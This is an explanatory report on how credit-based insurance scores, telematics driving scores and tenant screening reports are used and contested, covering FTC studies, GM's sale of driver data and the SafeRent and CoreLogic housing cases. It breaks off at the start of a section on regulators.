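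Policymakers worried less about opacity, The Society Pages reports, even though most insurers keep their formulas secret. Concern about it still had some influence on the law. In 2002 a national body of state insurance legislators published a model act, and the FTC found that 27 states had adopted it or something very similar by June 2006. The act banned insurers from using credit as the only reason to raise a price or refuse cover. It also required them to tell applicants that they used credit information, explain any adverse decision based on it, recalculate the price after a correction to the credit report, and file their models with the state regulator.

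Those rights would help Dana, whose file is wrong, but not a widower whose file accurately records the bills he missed after his wife died. The exceptions protect people like him. However, they cover only people whose bad credit has a respectable cause. They wouldn't help a driver who falls behind every winter because of low wages, since he has no extraordinary event to report.

### The insurers' reply

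The FTC examined 1.4 million car insurance policies from five companies, covering July 2000 to June 2001. For damage to other people's property, the companies paid out almost twice as much for the tenth of customers with the lowest credit-based insurance scores as for the tenth with the highest. After the FTC allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. Customers with low scores filed more claims, but for most types of cover their claims were no larger.

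The FTC also tested whether the scores were a proxy for race. Using them raised predicted risk by 10% on average for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites. When the model also included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC attributed only the difference, about one percentage point, to the scores acting as a proxy. It tried to build a score that predicted risk equally well with smaller gaps between groups, but could not.

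Critics had reasons to be wary of the FTC's data, which insurers supplied from a larger set commissioned by their trade associations. One of the five FTC commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the integrity of the data and thought the method was inadequate, according to insideARM. The FTC checked its figures against a separate claims database and found broadly the same pattern, but the company that ran the database also sold the score being tested. Better support comes from Texas, where the state insurance regulator reached a similar result in 2004 and 2005 with data from six insurers. All of this evidence is about twenty years old.

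Even if the scores still predict claims as well as they did, that would only address the objection that credit has nothing to do with claims. Kiviat's respondents were told as a fact that the scores predict claims, and most still did not call their use fair. The FTC's figures help to explain why. The tenth of customers with the lowest scores had only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so the owners of at least 88 of those cars would pay more because of other people's claims. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) made this a matter of what drivers deserve, complaining that people with spotless driving records could face higher premiums just because of their credit.

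Insurers have a good answer to the objection that credit scoring makes careful drivers with poor credit pay more. Every factor they use makes some careful drivers pay for others, including young drivers, who cannot change their age. If insurers drop credit, the cost falls on customers with good credit, who are mostly careful drivers too. R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes bans, argues in *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026) that a ban would penalise good drivers. Both sides therefore claim to defend good drivers, but they disagree about which ones should pay.

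If a widower's credit score fell after his wife died, it would be easier to decide whether to exempt him from credit-based car insurance pricing if anyone knew why credit predicts claims. The FTC considered several explanations and found too little evidence to choose among them. If credit predicts claims because careless people are careless with both money and cars, he drives no worse than he did before, and exempting him makes his price more accurate. If it does so because people who are short of money claim for small dents that richer drivers would pay to repair themselves, he will probably claim more, and other customers will pay for his exemption. People might still support the exemption out of sympathy, but it would make his price less accurate.

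### Limits on insurers in 2026

The prediction argument has kept insurance scoring legal in most of the United States. In November 2026, the R Street Institute listed bans in four states: California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan. Washington also banned insurers from using credit, but a court overturned the ban. Three of the four bans date from 2007 or earlier. The FTC reported that year that Hawaii barred credit information in car insurance by statute and that California and Massachusetts did so in effect through their regulation of rates.

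The backlash has been modest, given that only 36% of Kiviat's respondents called it fair to use credit in pricing car insurance. One reason may be that most drivers must buy it by law and cannot easily tell how much of the price comes from their credit.

Politicians have recently taken a renewed interest in insurers' use of credit scores. A Texas bill, HB 1368, would ban insurers from using the scores in personal car and home insurance from January 2028, according to Santiago (2026), in *Texas bill would kill credit scores in personal insurance pricing*. The proposal comes even though Texas's own regulator confirmed two decades earlier that the scores predict claims. In August, Democrats in Congress asked for more data on how home insurers set prices, as Davidson (2026) reports in *Dems cite climate concerns to probe insurers' use of credit scores*.

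*New Georgia insurance commissioner looks to lower costs without unsettling industry* (Bunch, 2026) reports that Keisha Sean Waites won Georgia's November election for insurance commissioner after campaigning to ban the use of credit scores and ZIP codes in premiums. The state legislature would have to pass the ban. Waites has said that neither factor is related to risk, but the FTC's evidence contradicts this for credit. She also promised cheaper insurance, which may be all that some voters wanted, and Democrats won across the state, so the result is poor evidence that Georgians object to credit scores on principle.

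### Employers and the story behind the debt

Employers also check the credit reports of job applicants. CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, a page from the credit bureaus' trade association, summarises Kiviat's research on how employers interpret these reports. Employers tried to work out what had caused an unpaid debt and tested whether candidates could explain it in a way that redeemed them. In effect, they made the exceptions for misfortune that policymakers had wanted insurers to make, but case by case and without a rule.

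Employers can let job applicants explain their debts, which no insurance formula does, but the result depends on who is listening. Kiviat found that judgments about when it is legitimate to have unpaid debts seemed to depend at least partly on social background. An applicant with medical debts may get sympathy from a manager who has had the same trouble, while someone who borrowed to support relatives may not. Replacing the score with a person's judgment brings back the discretion that lenders gave up when they moved from credit managers to scorecards.

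### Does a new purpose offend in itself?

Judging by the uses they approve, people mostly do not object to data being used for a new purpose in itself. Police issue speeding tickets to punish and deter offenders, yet three quarters of Kiviat's respondents thought it fair for insurers to set prices by them. About as many accepted lenders using records of rent payments, which begin as a matter between tenant and landlord.

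People also object to some data even when it is used only for its original purpose. Asked about a device that an insurer fits to a car solely to price the policy, 50% of respondents thought it fair to use its data on braking and turning, but only about 30% accepted the use of data on when or where the car was driven. The device, the company and the purpose were the same, so the difference must come from what people thought the data meant. Respondents could link hard braking to accidents, but they could think of many innocent reasons to drive at night.

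When a score is used for a new purpose, people ask again whether it is relevant and whether the result is deserved. Late payments seem relevant to a loan, but their link to car insurance is weaker, so people start to ask about the medical bills and divorces behind the score. Contextual integrity explains this pattern only in part. A norm against sharing credit data with insurers would explain the low rating for credit scores, but not why the survey respondents were so willing to let tickets and rent records be shared.

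The case against scope creep is stronger than these survey answers suggest, because the harm can compound when many companies use the same data. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, a law review article, describes how a bad credit report can raise the cost of insurance while making it harder to get a job that would pay for it. The person then falls further behind, and the report gets worse. Even if each company uses relevant data and predicts accurately, together they help cause the failure they predict.

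A few of Kiviat's respondents complained that people could suffer twice for the same event, but this was one of the less common objections. The survey's design gave them little reason to think of it, because they judged one company and one kind of data at a time. Nobody had to consider a borrower who misses one payment and is then penalized for it by a bank, an insurer, a letting agency and a prospective employer.

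## Why do some drivers volunteer to be scored, and why did secret scoring lead to penalties?

Car insurers can look up a driver's credit without much cooperation from the driver, but they normally need consent to record how that person drives through telematics. Drivers can therefore refuse telematics, usually losing little by doing so, and most do. General Motors (GM) avoided the need for cooperation by collecting driving data through its cars and selling it to companies that supplied insurers. It has agreed to pay more than $230 million to settle the resulting cases. GM's data and its use were much like those in voluntary telematics, so comparing the two helps show what difference a choice makes.

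### How a telematics score works

A telematics device counts events such as hard braking, and the insurer turns the counts into a score that it uses to set a price. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from the psychologist Gigerenzer's book on living with algorithms, describes the published scheme of one of the first telematics insurers. Drivers start each month with 100 points for each of four behaviours and lose points for each event, such as 20 for the first rapid acceleration. At the end of the month, the insurer multiplies the remaining points for each behaviour by a weight and adds up the results.

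The description matches S-Drive, a policy from the insurer Sparkassen DirektVersicherung. It was the first insurance in Germany priced on how people drive, starting with contracts from January 2014, according to PTOLEMUS's *The first UBI programme in Germany has a price*. The weights appear in *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring*, a 2018 report by SVRV, the council that advises the German government on consumer affairs.

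Suppose Dana has bought her car, works some night shifts at a city hospital and takes out a policy like this. In this example, she loses 20 points for every event, though the real scheme may deduct a different number for later events.

| Behaviour | Events this month | Points left | Weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or rapid acceleration | 2 | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Speeding | 1 | 80 | 30% | 24 |
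| Driving at night | 3 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Driving in the city | 5 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **56** |

Dana can check this sum herself, which she could not do with the lender's scorecard. But she lost points for braking hard to avoid a cyclist and for speeding when she was not really speeding. Without those two events, she would have scored 70. The SVRV reports that some drivers lost points because an outdated map still showed a lower speed limit from finished roadworks.

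Someone who braked and sped exactly as Dana did, but drove only by day and in the countryside, would have scored 78. In *Verbraucher-Scoring*, Gigerenzer, Wagner and colleagues (2019) raise the same objection about night shifts as one of Kiviat's respondents, and extend it to people who have to drive in the city for work.

They also found that German telematics insurers usually told customers which factors counted, typically between three and nine, while credit bureaus kept their formulas secret. Disclosing the factors did not guarantee that the formulas were sound. The SVRV called the S-Drive weights a rule of thumb and could not say whether they reflected each behaviour's effect on accidents. Another insurer, HUK-Coburg, had expected modest speeding to matter but found a clear link to accidents only when drivers exceeded the limit by more than 30 km/h.

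### One insurer's volunteers

The most detailed evidence on who volunteers comes from the United States. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large insurer that introduced monitoring between 2012 and 2016. They had records on more than a million drivers in 22 states and the prices the insurer's main competitors would have quoted them.

The insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. It told them that the device would track mileage, night driving, high speed and hard braking, but not exactly how these affected the discount. Volunteers got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6%, and a further discount or surcharge at renewal, depending on their driving. The device beeped when it recorded something that counted against them. Customers who declined paid the same base price as those who joined.

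Safe drivers are more likely to volunteer, so comparing volunteers with everyone else would exaggerate the effect of monitoring. Jin and Vasserman instead compared each volunteer's claims during the monitored period with their claims afterwards, and subtracted the change over the same time among unmonitored customers. Volunteers made 23% fewer claims in the monitored period. The device was in use for only 142 days of that period on average, so the researchers estimate that a full six months of monitoring would have cut claims by about 30%.

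This change in behaviour explained 64% of the gap in claims between volunteers and other customers. The rest came from volunteers already being safer drivers. After monitoring ended, the best-scoring fifth of volunteers had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. The score therefore captured differences that the insurer's other data, including credit records, had missed.

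In 2019, Gigerenzer and colleagues found no published evidence that telematics policies reduce accidents, and this study partly fills that gap. But the 30% figure applies only to people who chose to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman expect a smaller effect on others, because people who decline may be less able to change how they drive.

### Why most drivers turned it down

Only about 10 to 20% of new customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman modelled how customers choose between policies to work out why so many refused a discount. They estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being monitored.

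The discounts were small by comparison. Customers paid an average of $632 for six months of insurance, so the joining discount was worth about $29. Volunteers also got an average of about 7% off at each renewal, or roughly $44. A driver who would pay $93 to avoid monitoring and expected an average discount would come out ahead only at the second renewal, a year after joining.

The $93 is hard to interpret because Jin and Vasserman inferred it from people's choices and did not ask for their reasons. It includes lost privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of making another decision. In *Auto Insurance Telematics*, an undated online survey by the Insurance Research Council, an industry research group, 54% of those who had refused monitoring and expected to keep refusing gave privacy as a reason. In the same group, 29% thought monitoring would not cut their costs and 19% thought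 it would raise them.

Richard Peter, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, offers a different explanation in a theoretical model with Julia Holzapfel and Andreas Richter. According to Snee, writing for the university, drivers in the model stay away because they do not understand the algorithm and fear it will class them as bad drivers even if they take no unnecessary risks. Dana's cyclist is this sort of case, since a sensor records the braking but not the reason for it. Peter mentions a German insurer that dropped a telematics pilot after drivers swamped its phone lines to explain why they did not deserve a penalty.

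This seems to contradict Jin and Vasserman's finding that a more precise score would have done little to persuade people to join. But they calculated the effect of the random error the score actually contained, while Peter's drivers worry about error they cannot measure. If customers believed the score was less accurate than it was, Jin and Vasserman's model could have included that fear in the $93. Neither study included questions about drivers' beliefs, so it is unclear how much of their reluctance comes from mistrust of the score.

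### How many take part, and do they save?

Participation has grown but is still low. Peter put it at about 5% of the market worldwide. The best recent official figures come from the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025), a survey of 18 insurers with 81% of the state's market. Sixteen of them ran telematics programmes, which covered 13.2% of their policies in 2023, up from 9.5% in 2021.

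JD Power's *Rate Pressure, Customer Retention and Digital Engagement Top Insurance Industry Challenges* reports that 17% of insurers offered shoppers policies that score their driving in 2025, compared with 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2023. These figures don't show how many drivers accepted. Customers were least satisfied with programmes that used a phone app, the most common method, and most satisfied when the car collected the data.

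The Maryland regulator also asked how prices changed at renewal in 2023. Telematics scores lowered the premium on 31% of enrolled policies, raised it on 24% and left it unchanged on 45%. The regulator concluded that drivers had only about a 31% chance of a reduction. In *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, DeLong (2025) went further and said that most enrolled drivers had not saved money.

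The figures do not support that conclusion, because they show changes at one renewal, not whether drivers paid less than they would have without telematics. Many insurers set a telematics discount once and keep it, so a driver who had been getting 10% off since 2021 would count as unchanged. Some people who joined in 2023 had not yet reached a renewal. On the other hand, the figures leave out drivers who had quit the programme or cancelled their policies, perhaps because of a bad score. The finding that volunteers can lose money does hold up. DeLong lists Allstate, Geico, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers among the insurers that charge more for a poor score, while others, including State Farm and USAA, say they only give discounts.

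A survey by the IoT Insurance Observatory, an industry think tank, and Arity, which supplies driving data and analytics to insurers, found more favourable attitudes. According to Insurance Journal, 82% of policyholders viewed telematics apps positively and 52% would share an existing driving score to get a personalised price. The 52% included only people who already liked the apps and were open to switching policies. When asked which pricing model they preferred, respondents most often chose traditional pricing, at 24%.

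### General Motors and Smart Driver

GM's Smart Driver programme ran from 2016 to 2024 and enrolled millions of people. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that GM presented it as a way to become a safer driver. Most customers joined at the dealership while buying a car, in a single sign-up that also covered OnStar, GM's emergency and navigation service. Many said they were pressured to agree. State attorneys general allege that dealership staff earned bonuses for enrolling people and that GM ranked dealerships by how many they enrolled.

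GM had promised not to give insurers the data without customers' express agreement. Investigators in California found that between 2020 and 2024 it sold driving and location data to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, which planned to build a driver rating that insurers could use to set prices. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) puts GM's earnings from these sales at about $20 million nationwide. The data showed insurers when each trip began and ended, how often the driver braked or accelerated hard, and whether they broke the speed limit. The states allege that GM also wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them, and that when it found the mistake it quietly removed them from the programme without recalling their data.

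The New York Times exposed the sales in 2024, and GM closed the programme after an outcry. The FTC announced a complaint in January 2025, accusing the company of using a misleading enrolment process and selling data without consent. Its final order, in January 2026, bans GM for five years from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on people for lenders and insurers. For 20 years GM must get customers' express consent before collecting or sharing such data, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to the emergency services.

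State penalties followed. In May 2026, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, and on 29 October it agreed to pay $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). The states say GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. The October settlement comes to about $21 per driver and is eleven times what GM reportedly earned from the sales. A separate Texas lawsuit is ongoing.

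The FTC did not object to insurers tracking cars, though Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said, "People bought a car, not a tracking device." Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for credit bureaus, had asked the FTC to drop its five-year ban on GM sharing driving data with consumer reporting agencies, arguing that the ban would harm consumers. The insurers' association added that it would limit competition and burden smaller insurers. The FTC (2026) replied that GM drivers could still get discounts by sending their driving data directly to their insurers through phone apps and devices in the car. After the ban ends, GM may resume sharing data with the agencies if customers expressly agree. The order does not restrict driving scores themselves, only the hidden data sharing behind them.

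### Was it the secrecy, the missing consent or the price?

Smart Driver differed from the insurers' own programmes in three ways: GM's customers did not know where their data went, had not agreed to send it there, and in some cases paid more as a result. Because these differences occurred together, the comparison alone cannot show which mattered most.

California penalized GM even though drivers there had not paid higher premiums because of GM's sales of driving data. State law stops insurers from using such data to set rates, and investigators found that the sales had not raised Californians' premiums. GM still had to pay the largest penalty California had ever imposed under its privacy law. Higher premiums elsewhere may have helped start the investigation, since state prosecutors began their inquiry after press reports that insurers in other places had raised rates, partly to see whether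 the same had happened in California. However, the state's privacy agency had started looking into connected cars in 2023, before those reports.

In Maryland, telematics scores raised premiums on 62,000 policies in 2023, in programmes where customers had signed consent forms. Some drivers complained to the regulator about price increases and inaccurate data, but the response was a survey and a proposed law, not a penalty. Price increases seem to cause companies much less trouble when customers have already agreed to the monitoring.

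Secrecy and missing consent are harder to separate, because nobody can consent to a practice they don't know about. Credit-based insurance scores are a rough comparison. Many states require insurers to disclose these scores but not to get permission, and the scores have met only modest resistance. This suggests that people tolerate an open practice they did not choose more readily than a hidden one. But GM also broke an explicit promise, which may have angered people more than silence would have.

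The penalties also tell us more about the law than about what bothered drivers. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving data. A company that openly forced every customer to accept monitoring might anger more people but leave prosecutors with a weaker case.

Who received the data explains the difference better than the type of data does. Half of Kiviat's survey respondents called it fair for insurers to price on braking and turning, and the volunteers in Jin and Vasserman's study handed over much the same information that GM sold. But the insurer in that study kept its monitoring data to itself, and the researchers found no trace of the data in competitors' price filings. Dana would expect her insurer to know about her hard braking if she had plugged in its device, but not if her car's manufacturer had sold it the record.

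Choice may also make telematics acceptable by letting likely critics leave. In Jin and Vasserman's study, 27% of drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Almost all of them dropped out during a two-month grace period, when the insurer showed them what discount to expect and they could still quit without a penalty. Drivers heading for a bad score could unplug the device. GM's customers could not opt out in this way, and neither can people whose credit records raise their premiums.

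The right to challenge a telematics score has played a smaller part, since volunteers have only a limited right to do so. Most insurers in Maryland's survey let customers correct a trip in the app, for instance if they had been a passenger, but often only within a few days. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2025) backed a bill that would have required insurers to disclose what data they collect and set up a process for contesting its accuracy. The bill passed the state Senate but did not advance in the House, according to Insurance Business' *Maryland sees steady growth in telematics use but concerns over transparency persist*. In March 2026, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) supported a similar bill.

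### Does refusal stay free?

Drivers who turn down telematics have no grievance as long as they pay what they would have paid anyway. But they could end up paying more even if no insurer adds a fee for refusing, through a process economists call *unravelling*.

Suppose an insurer covers four drivers whose claims cost it $600, $700, $800 and $900 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $750. Then it offers to monitor anyone who agrees and charge them their true cost. The $600 driver joins and saves $150. The other three cost $800 on average, so the insurer raises their price to $800, and the $700 driver joins to save $100. The remaining two cost $850 on average, so their price rises to $850, and the $800 driver joins to save $50. The last driver pays $900, because the insurer can now infer from the refusal to be monitored that this driver is the worst risk.

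Dislike of monitoring can stop the process. If each of the four drivers would pay $93 to avoid being monitored, the first two still join because they save more than that, but the $800 driver would save only $50 and declines. That driver's price has still risen from $750 to $850, solely because other drivers agreed to be monitored.

Unravelling did not happen at Jin and Vasserman's insurer, where refusers and volunteers faced the same base price. Jin and Vasserman attribute this to drivers' dislike of monitoring and to competitors that would have taken any customers the insurer tried to surcharge. But for most of the study period, no other insurer offered monitoring in the three states where they analysed competition, so refusers could switch to a rival that did not monitor anyone. In Maryland, 16 of the 18 large insurers surveyed now have telematics programmes, so a refuser who shops around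 is likely to be offered monitoring again.

Joining has also become easier. Drivers with a phone app or a connected car do not have to plug in a device, and DeLong reports that some insurers make telematics the default option in online quotes. Insurers also have a financial incentive to encourage joining. In *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (NBER, 2021), Jin and Vasserman calculate that the insurer they studied could have made more money with a larger joining discount, which would have drawn in many more drivers, and a smaller reward for safe driving afterwards.

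Rising premiums add to the pressure. JD Power found that 57% of customers shopped around for car insurance in 2025, a record. Drivers who need insurance to drive and can barely afford it may see the discounted price for being monitored as the normal price, and the full price as a charge for privacy. They may sign up with the resignation that Turow and colleagues found among people who trade data for supermarket discounts.

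Maryland law only partly protects drivers who refuse monitoring. With a few exceptions, it forbids insurers to require telematics as a condition of accepting a driver. But an insurer could raise its standard rates by a fifth and return most of the increase to monitored drivers without requiring telematics, though regulators might still object to the rates.

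## Why is tenant screening fought in court instead of being accepted?

Renters who refuse tenant screening usually can't get the apartment, while drivers who refuse telematics can still buy ordinary insurance. But borrowers also have little choice about credit scoring, and they mostly put up with it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives renters and borrowers the same right to dispute errors, but it helps renters much less because of how companies produce tenant reports and how quickly landlords fill apartments.

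### How a tenant report is put together

Landlords once relied on references and word of mouth. In the 1990s, as courts and credit bureaus digitised their records, companies began to combine those records into reports for landlords. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022) examined 17 of these companies. A standard report covers credit, criminal and eviction history and costs about $25 to $35, which applicants usually pay through an application fee. Many companies add a score or a recommendation to accept or reject.

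Credit history comes from the big bureaus. Criminal and eviction records are harder to collect because more than 13,000 courts hold them, and some courts withhold identifying details to protect privacy. Screening companies often buy copies from data brokers, which may update them only occasionally. A company then has to work out which records belong to the applicant.

Some companies have matched records on first and last name alone. Others have used "wildcard" searches, which match on part of a name, such as a first initial and surname. Both methods make more errors for people with common surnames, and 26 surnames cover a quarter of Hispanic Americans. Checking by hand would catch many errors, but RealPage, a large screening company, disclosed in court that it paid 22 cents for a court record and $7 to verify one. Only five of the 17 companies advertised any manual checks. Landlords are the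 customers, and they are more likely to complain about an eviction that a company missed than about one it wrongly included.

Credit bureaus had the same problem until a lawsuit by several states forced them to change. From 2018 the three largest required a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth before adding a public record to a credit report. They eventually removed all civil judgments, with little effect on credit scores. Tenant screening companies did not adopt the stricter rule.

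An eviction record can mislead even when it is matched to the right tenant. The record begins when a landlord files a case, so a report may show the filing but not that the tenant paid, won or had already moved out. Researchers who studied 3.6 million court records from 12 states classed an average of 22% of each state's eviction cases as ambiguous or false. That figure describes court records, not screening reports. The CFPB found no definitive estimate of how often screening companies attach a record to the wrong person.

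Whether someone has paid rent on time is the most relevant information for screening tenants, but industry estimates suggest that credit files include rent payments for only about 2% of renters.

### Dana applies for an apartment

Suppose Dana Lopez wants to move closer to the hospital where she works. She has had the wrongly logged late payment deleted, and she has never been evicted or arrested. The landlord's screening company searches for "D. Lopez" and finds an eviction case against Daniel Lopez, who lived in the same county. Daniel's landlord dropped the case once he paid, but the broker's copy of the record doesn't show that it was dropped.

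The points below are invented. The landlord rejects anyone who scores below 500.

| Part of the score | Points for Dana's true record | Points the company gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 200 | 200 |
| Credit history | 180 | 180 |
| Eviction records | none: 120 | one filing: 20 |
| Criminal records | none: 80 | none: 80 |
| **Total** | **580** | **480** |

In some cases, landlords receive only a score or recommendation, according to *Digital Denials*, a report by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. A landlord who sees only the number 480 and the word "decline" can't tell whether the court record names someone other than the applicant.

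### Why the right to dispute comes too late

The landlord must send Dana an adverse action notice with the screening company's contact details, though renters told the CFPB that landlords don't always send one. Employers have to warn job applicants before rejecting them because of a background report, but landlords don't have to warn renters, so Dana learns of the problem only after losing the apartment. She gets the report, sees Daniel's case and disputes it. The company has up to 30 days to respond, and by then somebody else has moved in.

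Dana pays another fee and applies elsewhere. The second landlord uses a different screening company, but it bought its records from the same broker, so the error appears again. Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and justice, notes that many people pay hundreds of dollars in fees before they find a home, and that most landlords charge each adult separately.

Dana could not have prevented this by checking her report in advance. Companies usually create a report only when a landlord orders one, and she doesn't know which company a landlord will use. In 2006, there were an estimated 650 companies. Before applying for a mortgage, by contrast, she could check and correct her files at all three credit bureaus.

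The CFPB's *Consumer Snapshot* (2022) covers roughly 26,700 tenant screening complaints from January 2019 to September 2022. Of these, 17,240 were about incorrect information and nearly 5,000 were about how companies investigated problems. One renter's report included his twin brother's details. An active-duty soldier lost an apartment over someone else's felony, though he could not have stayed in the army with a felony record. Some people got an error removed, but the same company later reported it again.

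The CFPB also commissioned interviews and focus groups with 44 low- to middle-income renters. Most of those interviewed did not know what went into the reports. The CFPB acknowledges that neither the complaints nor the interviews show how common errors are. Tenant screening also drew few complaints compared with the millions about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, so the number of complaints cannot explain why it has met more resistance.

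### How landlords use the reports

Tenant screening scores are common, at least in California, where TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed 400 landlords and more than 1,000 renters. Almost two thirds of the landlords had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation.

So (2023), in *Which Information Matters*, tested how landlords respond to such reports by showing them simulated ones. The landlords tended to apply blanket rules, they treated an eviction filing as if the eviction had taken place, and the scores influenced their judgement. Landlords in an experiment don't lose rent by leaving a unit empty, so they may have been stricter than usual. But if they behave this way in practice, Dana would have a problem even if the report showed that Daniel's landlord had dropped the case. MIT DUSP's *How Tenant Screening Processes Influence Biased Rental Housing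 Exclusion* quotes So's proposal that courts seal eviction records when landlords file the cases.

*Racial Discrimination in Housing* (Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon, 2021) draws on interviews with 157 landlords in four cities and observations of them at work. Landlords with many properties relied on screening algorithms, while small landlords went by gut feeling, home visits and how applicants' children behaved. Dana might do better with a small landlord who would listen to her explanation. But this discretion also leaves room for prejudice, which the researchers found in landlords' ideas about what a good Black or Latino tenant was like.

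### The case for screening

Landlords have good reasons to check applicants. Most own between one and four rental units, so a single tenant who stops paying can cost them much of their rental income. Tenants can sue for negligence if a landlord fails to take ordinary care against an unreasonable risk of harm, and federal rules require landlords in subsidised housing to screen. The credit bureaus' trade association argues that capping application fees could lead landlords to spend too little on screening and endanger other tenants and staff.

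Companies also say that applying the same criteria to everyone reduces the risk of discrimination. One property manager, WinnResidential, hid the details of criminal records from its leasing staff because it worried that commissions would influence their decisions. The reason was defensible, but hiding the details made the process more opaque for applicants.

The evidence for tenant scores is weaker than the evidence for insurance scores. Insurers could point to tests by the FTC and the Texas regulator, but landlords have nothing comparable. TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, advertises that its tenant score can cut evictions and the number of tenants who leave owing rent by up to 7%. But the CFPB found no independent, publicly available evidence that tenant scores reliably predict how renters behave, and TransUnion and RealPage do not even define a bad tenant in the same way.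 The scores may still be useful, since the companies have plenty of data and customers who want fewer losses.

Credit history may also be a poor guide to whether someone will pay rent. In a survey of household bills, people said they gave top priority to rent or the mortgage. Someone who stops paying a credit card in a bad month may do so to pay the landlord.

### Housing voucher holders against SafeRent

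Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy paid directly to the landlord. The voucher covered about 69% of her rent. The property manager rejected her because of her SafeRent Score, a number between 200 and 800, and told her it did not accept appeals. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, she ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more.

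In May 2022 Louis sued SafeRent, together with another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, and a local non-profit. Borrowers who sue credit bureaus usually do so over errors, but Louis and Douglas objected to the score itself, not to mistakes in their files. They argued that it had a disparate impact, a claim that the effects test then allowed against lenders.

In their *Amended Complaint* (2022), the plaintiffs argued as follows:

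1. The score relies heavily on credit history, including debts that have nothing to do with rent.
2. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower credit scores on average, so they get lower SafeRent Scores.
3. Landlords set a minimum score and reject applicants below it, often without seeing the underlying data.
4. No business need justifies this for voucher holders. Housing authorities pay landlords an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent and pay more if the tenant's income falls, but the score ignores vouchers.

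On the second point, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, gives median credit scores of 612 for Black, 661 for Hispanic and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. The fourth point is the strongest but isn't decisive, because a voucher doesn't cover the tenant's own share of the rent, and SafeRent told landlords that its score also identified people who look after the property and stay longer.

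SafeRent argued that housing discrimination laws did not apply to screening companies. In July 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the housing claims, partly because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. The two sides then settled before trial.

The court approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million: $1.175 million for rejected applicants and administrative costs, and up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. For five years it may not give landlords a score or a score-based recommendation for voucher holders, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024). It can introduce a new score for them only if the National Fair Housing Alliance or a similar organisation validates it. SafeRent had until March 2025 to make these changes, so court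 supervision should last until about 2030.

SafeRent did not admit fault. It told the press that its scores were legal but that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive" (Fortune, 2024). Landlords can still get voucher holders' credit and eviction records, but they now have to interpret these themselves. Dana has no voucher, so the settlement does not help her.

### A mother and son against CoreLogic

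SafeRent used to be the tenant screening business of the data company CoreLogic, and another product from that period led to the main appeal ruling on screening companies. The facts below come from that ruling, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols*, which the federal Second Circuit appeals court issued on 20 February 2026.

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, ran his name through CoreLogic's CrimSAFE. The on-site manager, who saw only that the system had found a record, refused him.

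CoreLogic would not send Arroyo the report. It first demanded a power of attorney, which Mikhail was not mentally capable of granting, and then a copy of her court certificate with a visible seal. After eight months WinnResidential told her that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. She learned in April 2017 that the charge had been withdrawn. Mikhail was allowed to move in that June, ten days after a state commission held a hearing on her complaint.

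Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that screening by criminal record has a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. In 2023 the trial court rejected this claim but awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages for the months when CoreLogic had demanded a document that was impossible to provide. The appeals court overturned the award because Arroyo had never supplied a valid certificate. It also held that spending money to oppose CoreLogic's practices did not give the Center the right to sue.

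The Second Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination can apply to screening companies, but only if their conduct directly causes the refusal of housing. The landlord, WinnResidential, had chosen which offences counted, how far back to look and which employees saw the details, so the court concluded that the landlord had made the decision.

This leaves room for a case like Louis's, because SafeRent's customers could not change its formula and often could not see the data behind the score. The judge in Massachusetts only had to assume this was true, but tenants would need to prove it at trial. The appeals court's ruling binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not in Massachusetts.

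The Arroyo case also shows how hard it can be for an applicant to find anyone who will take responsibility for a refusal. WinnResidential told the state commission that it did not know the facts behind CoreLogic's findings because it trusted the company's reports, while CoreLogic argued in its defence that the landlord had made the decision.

### Regulators and lawmakers

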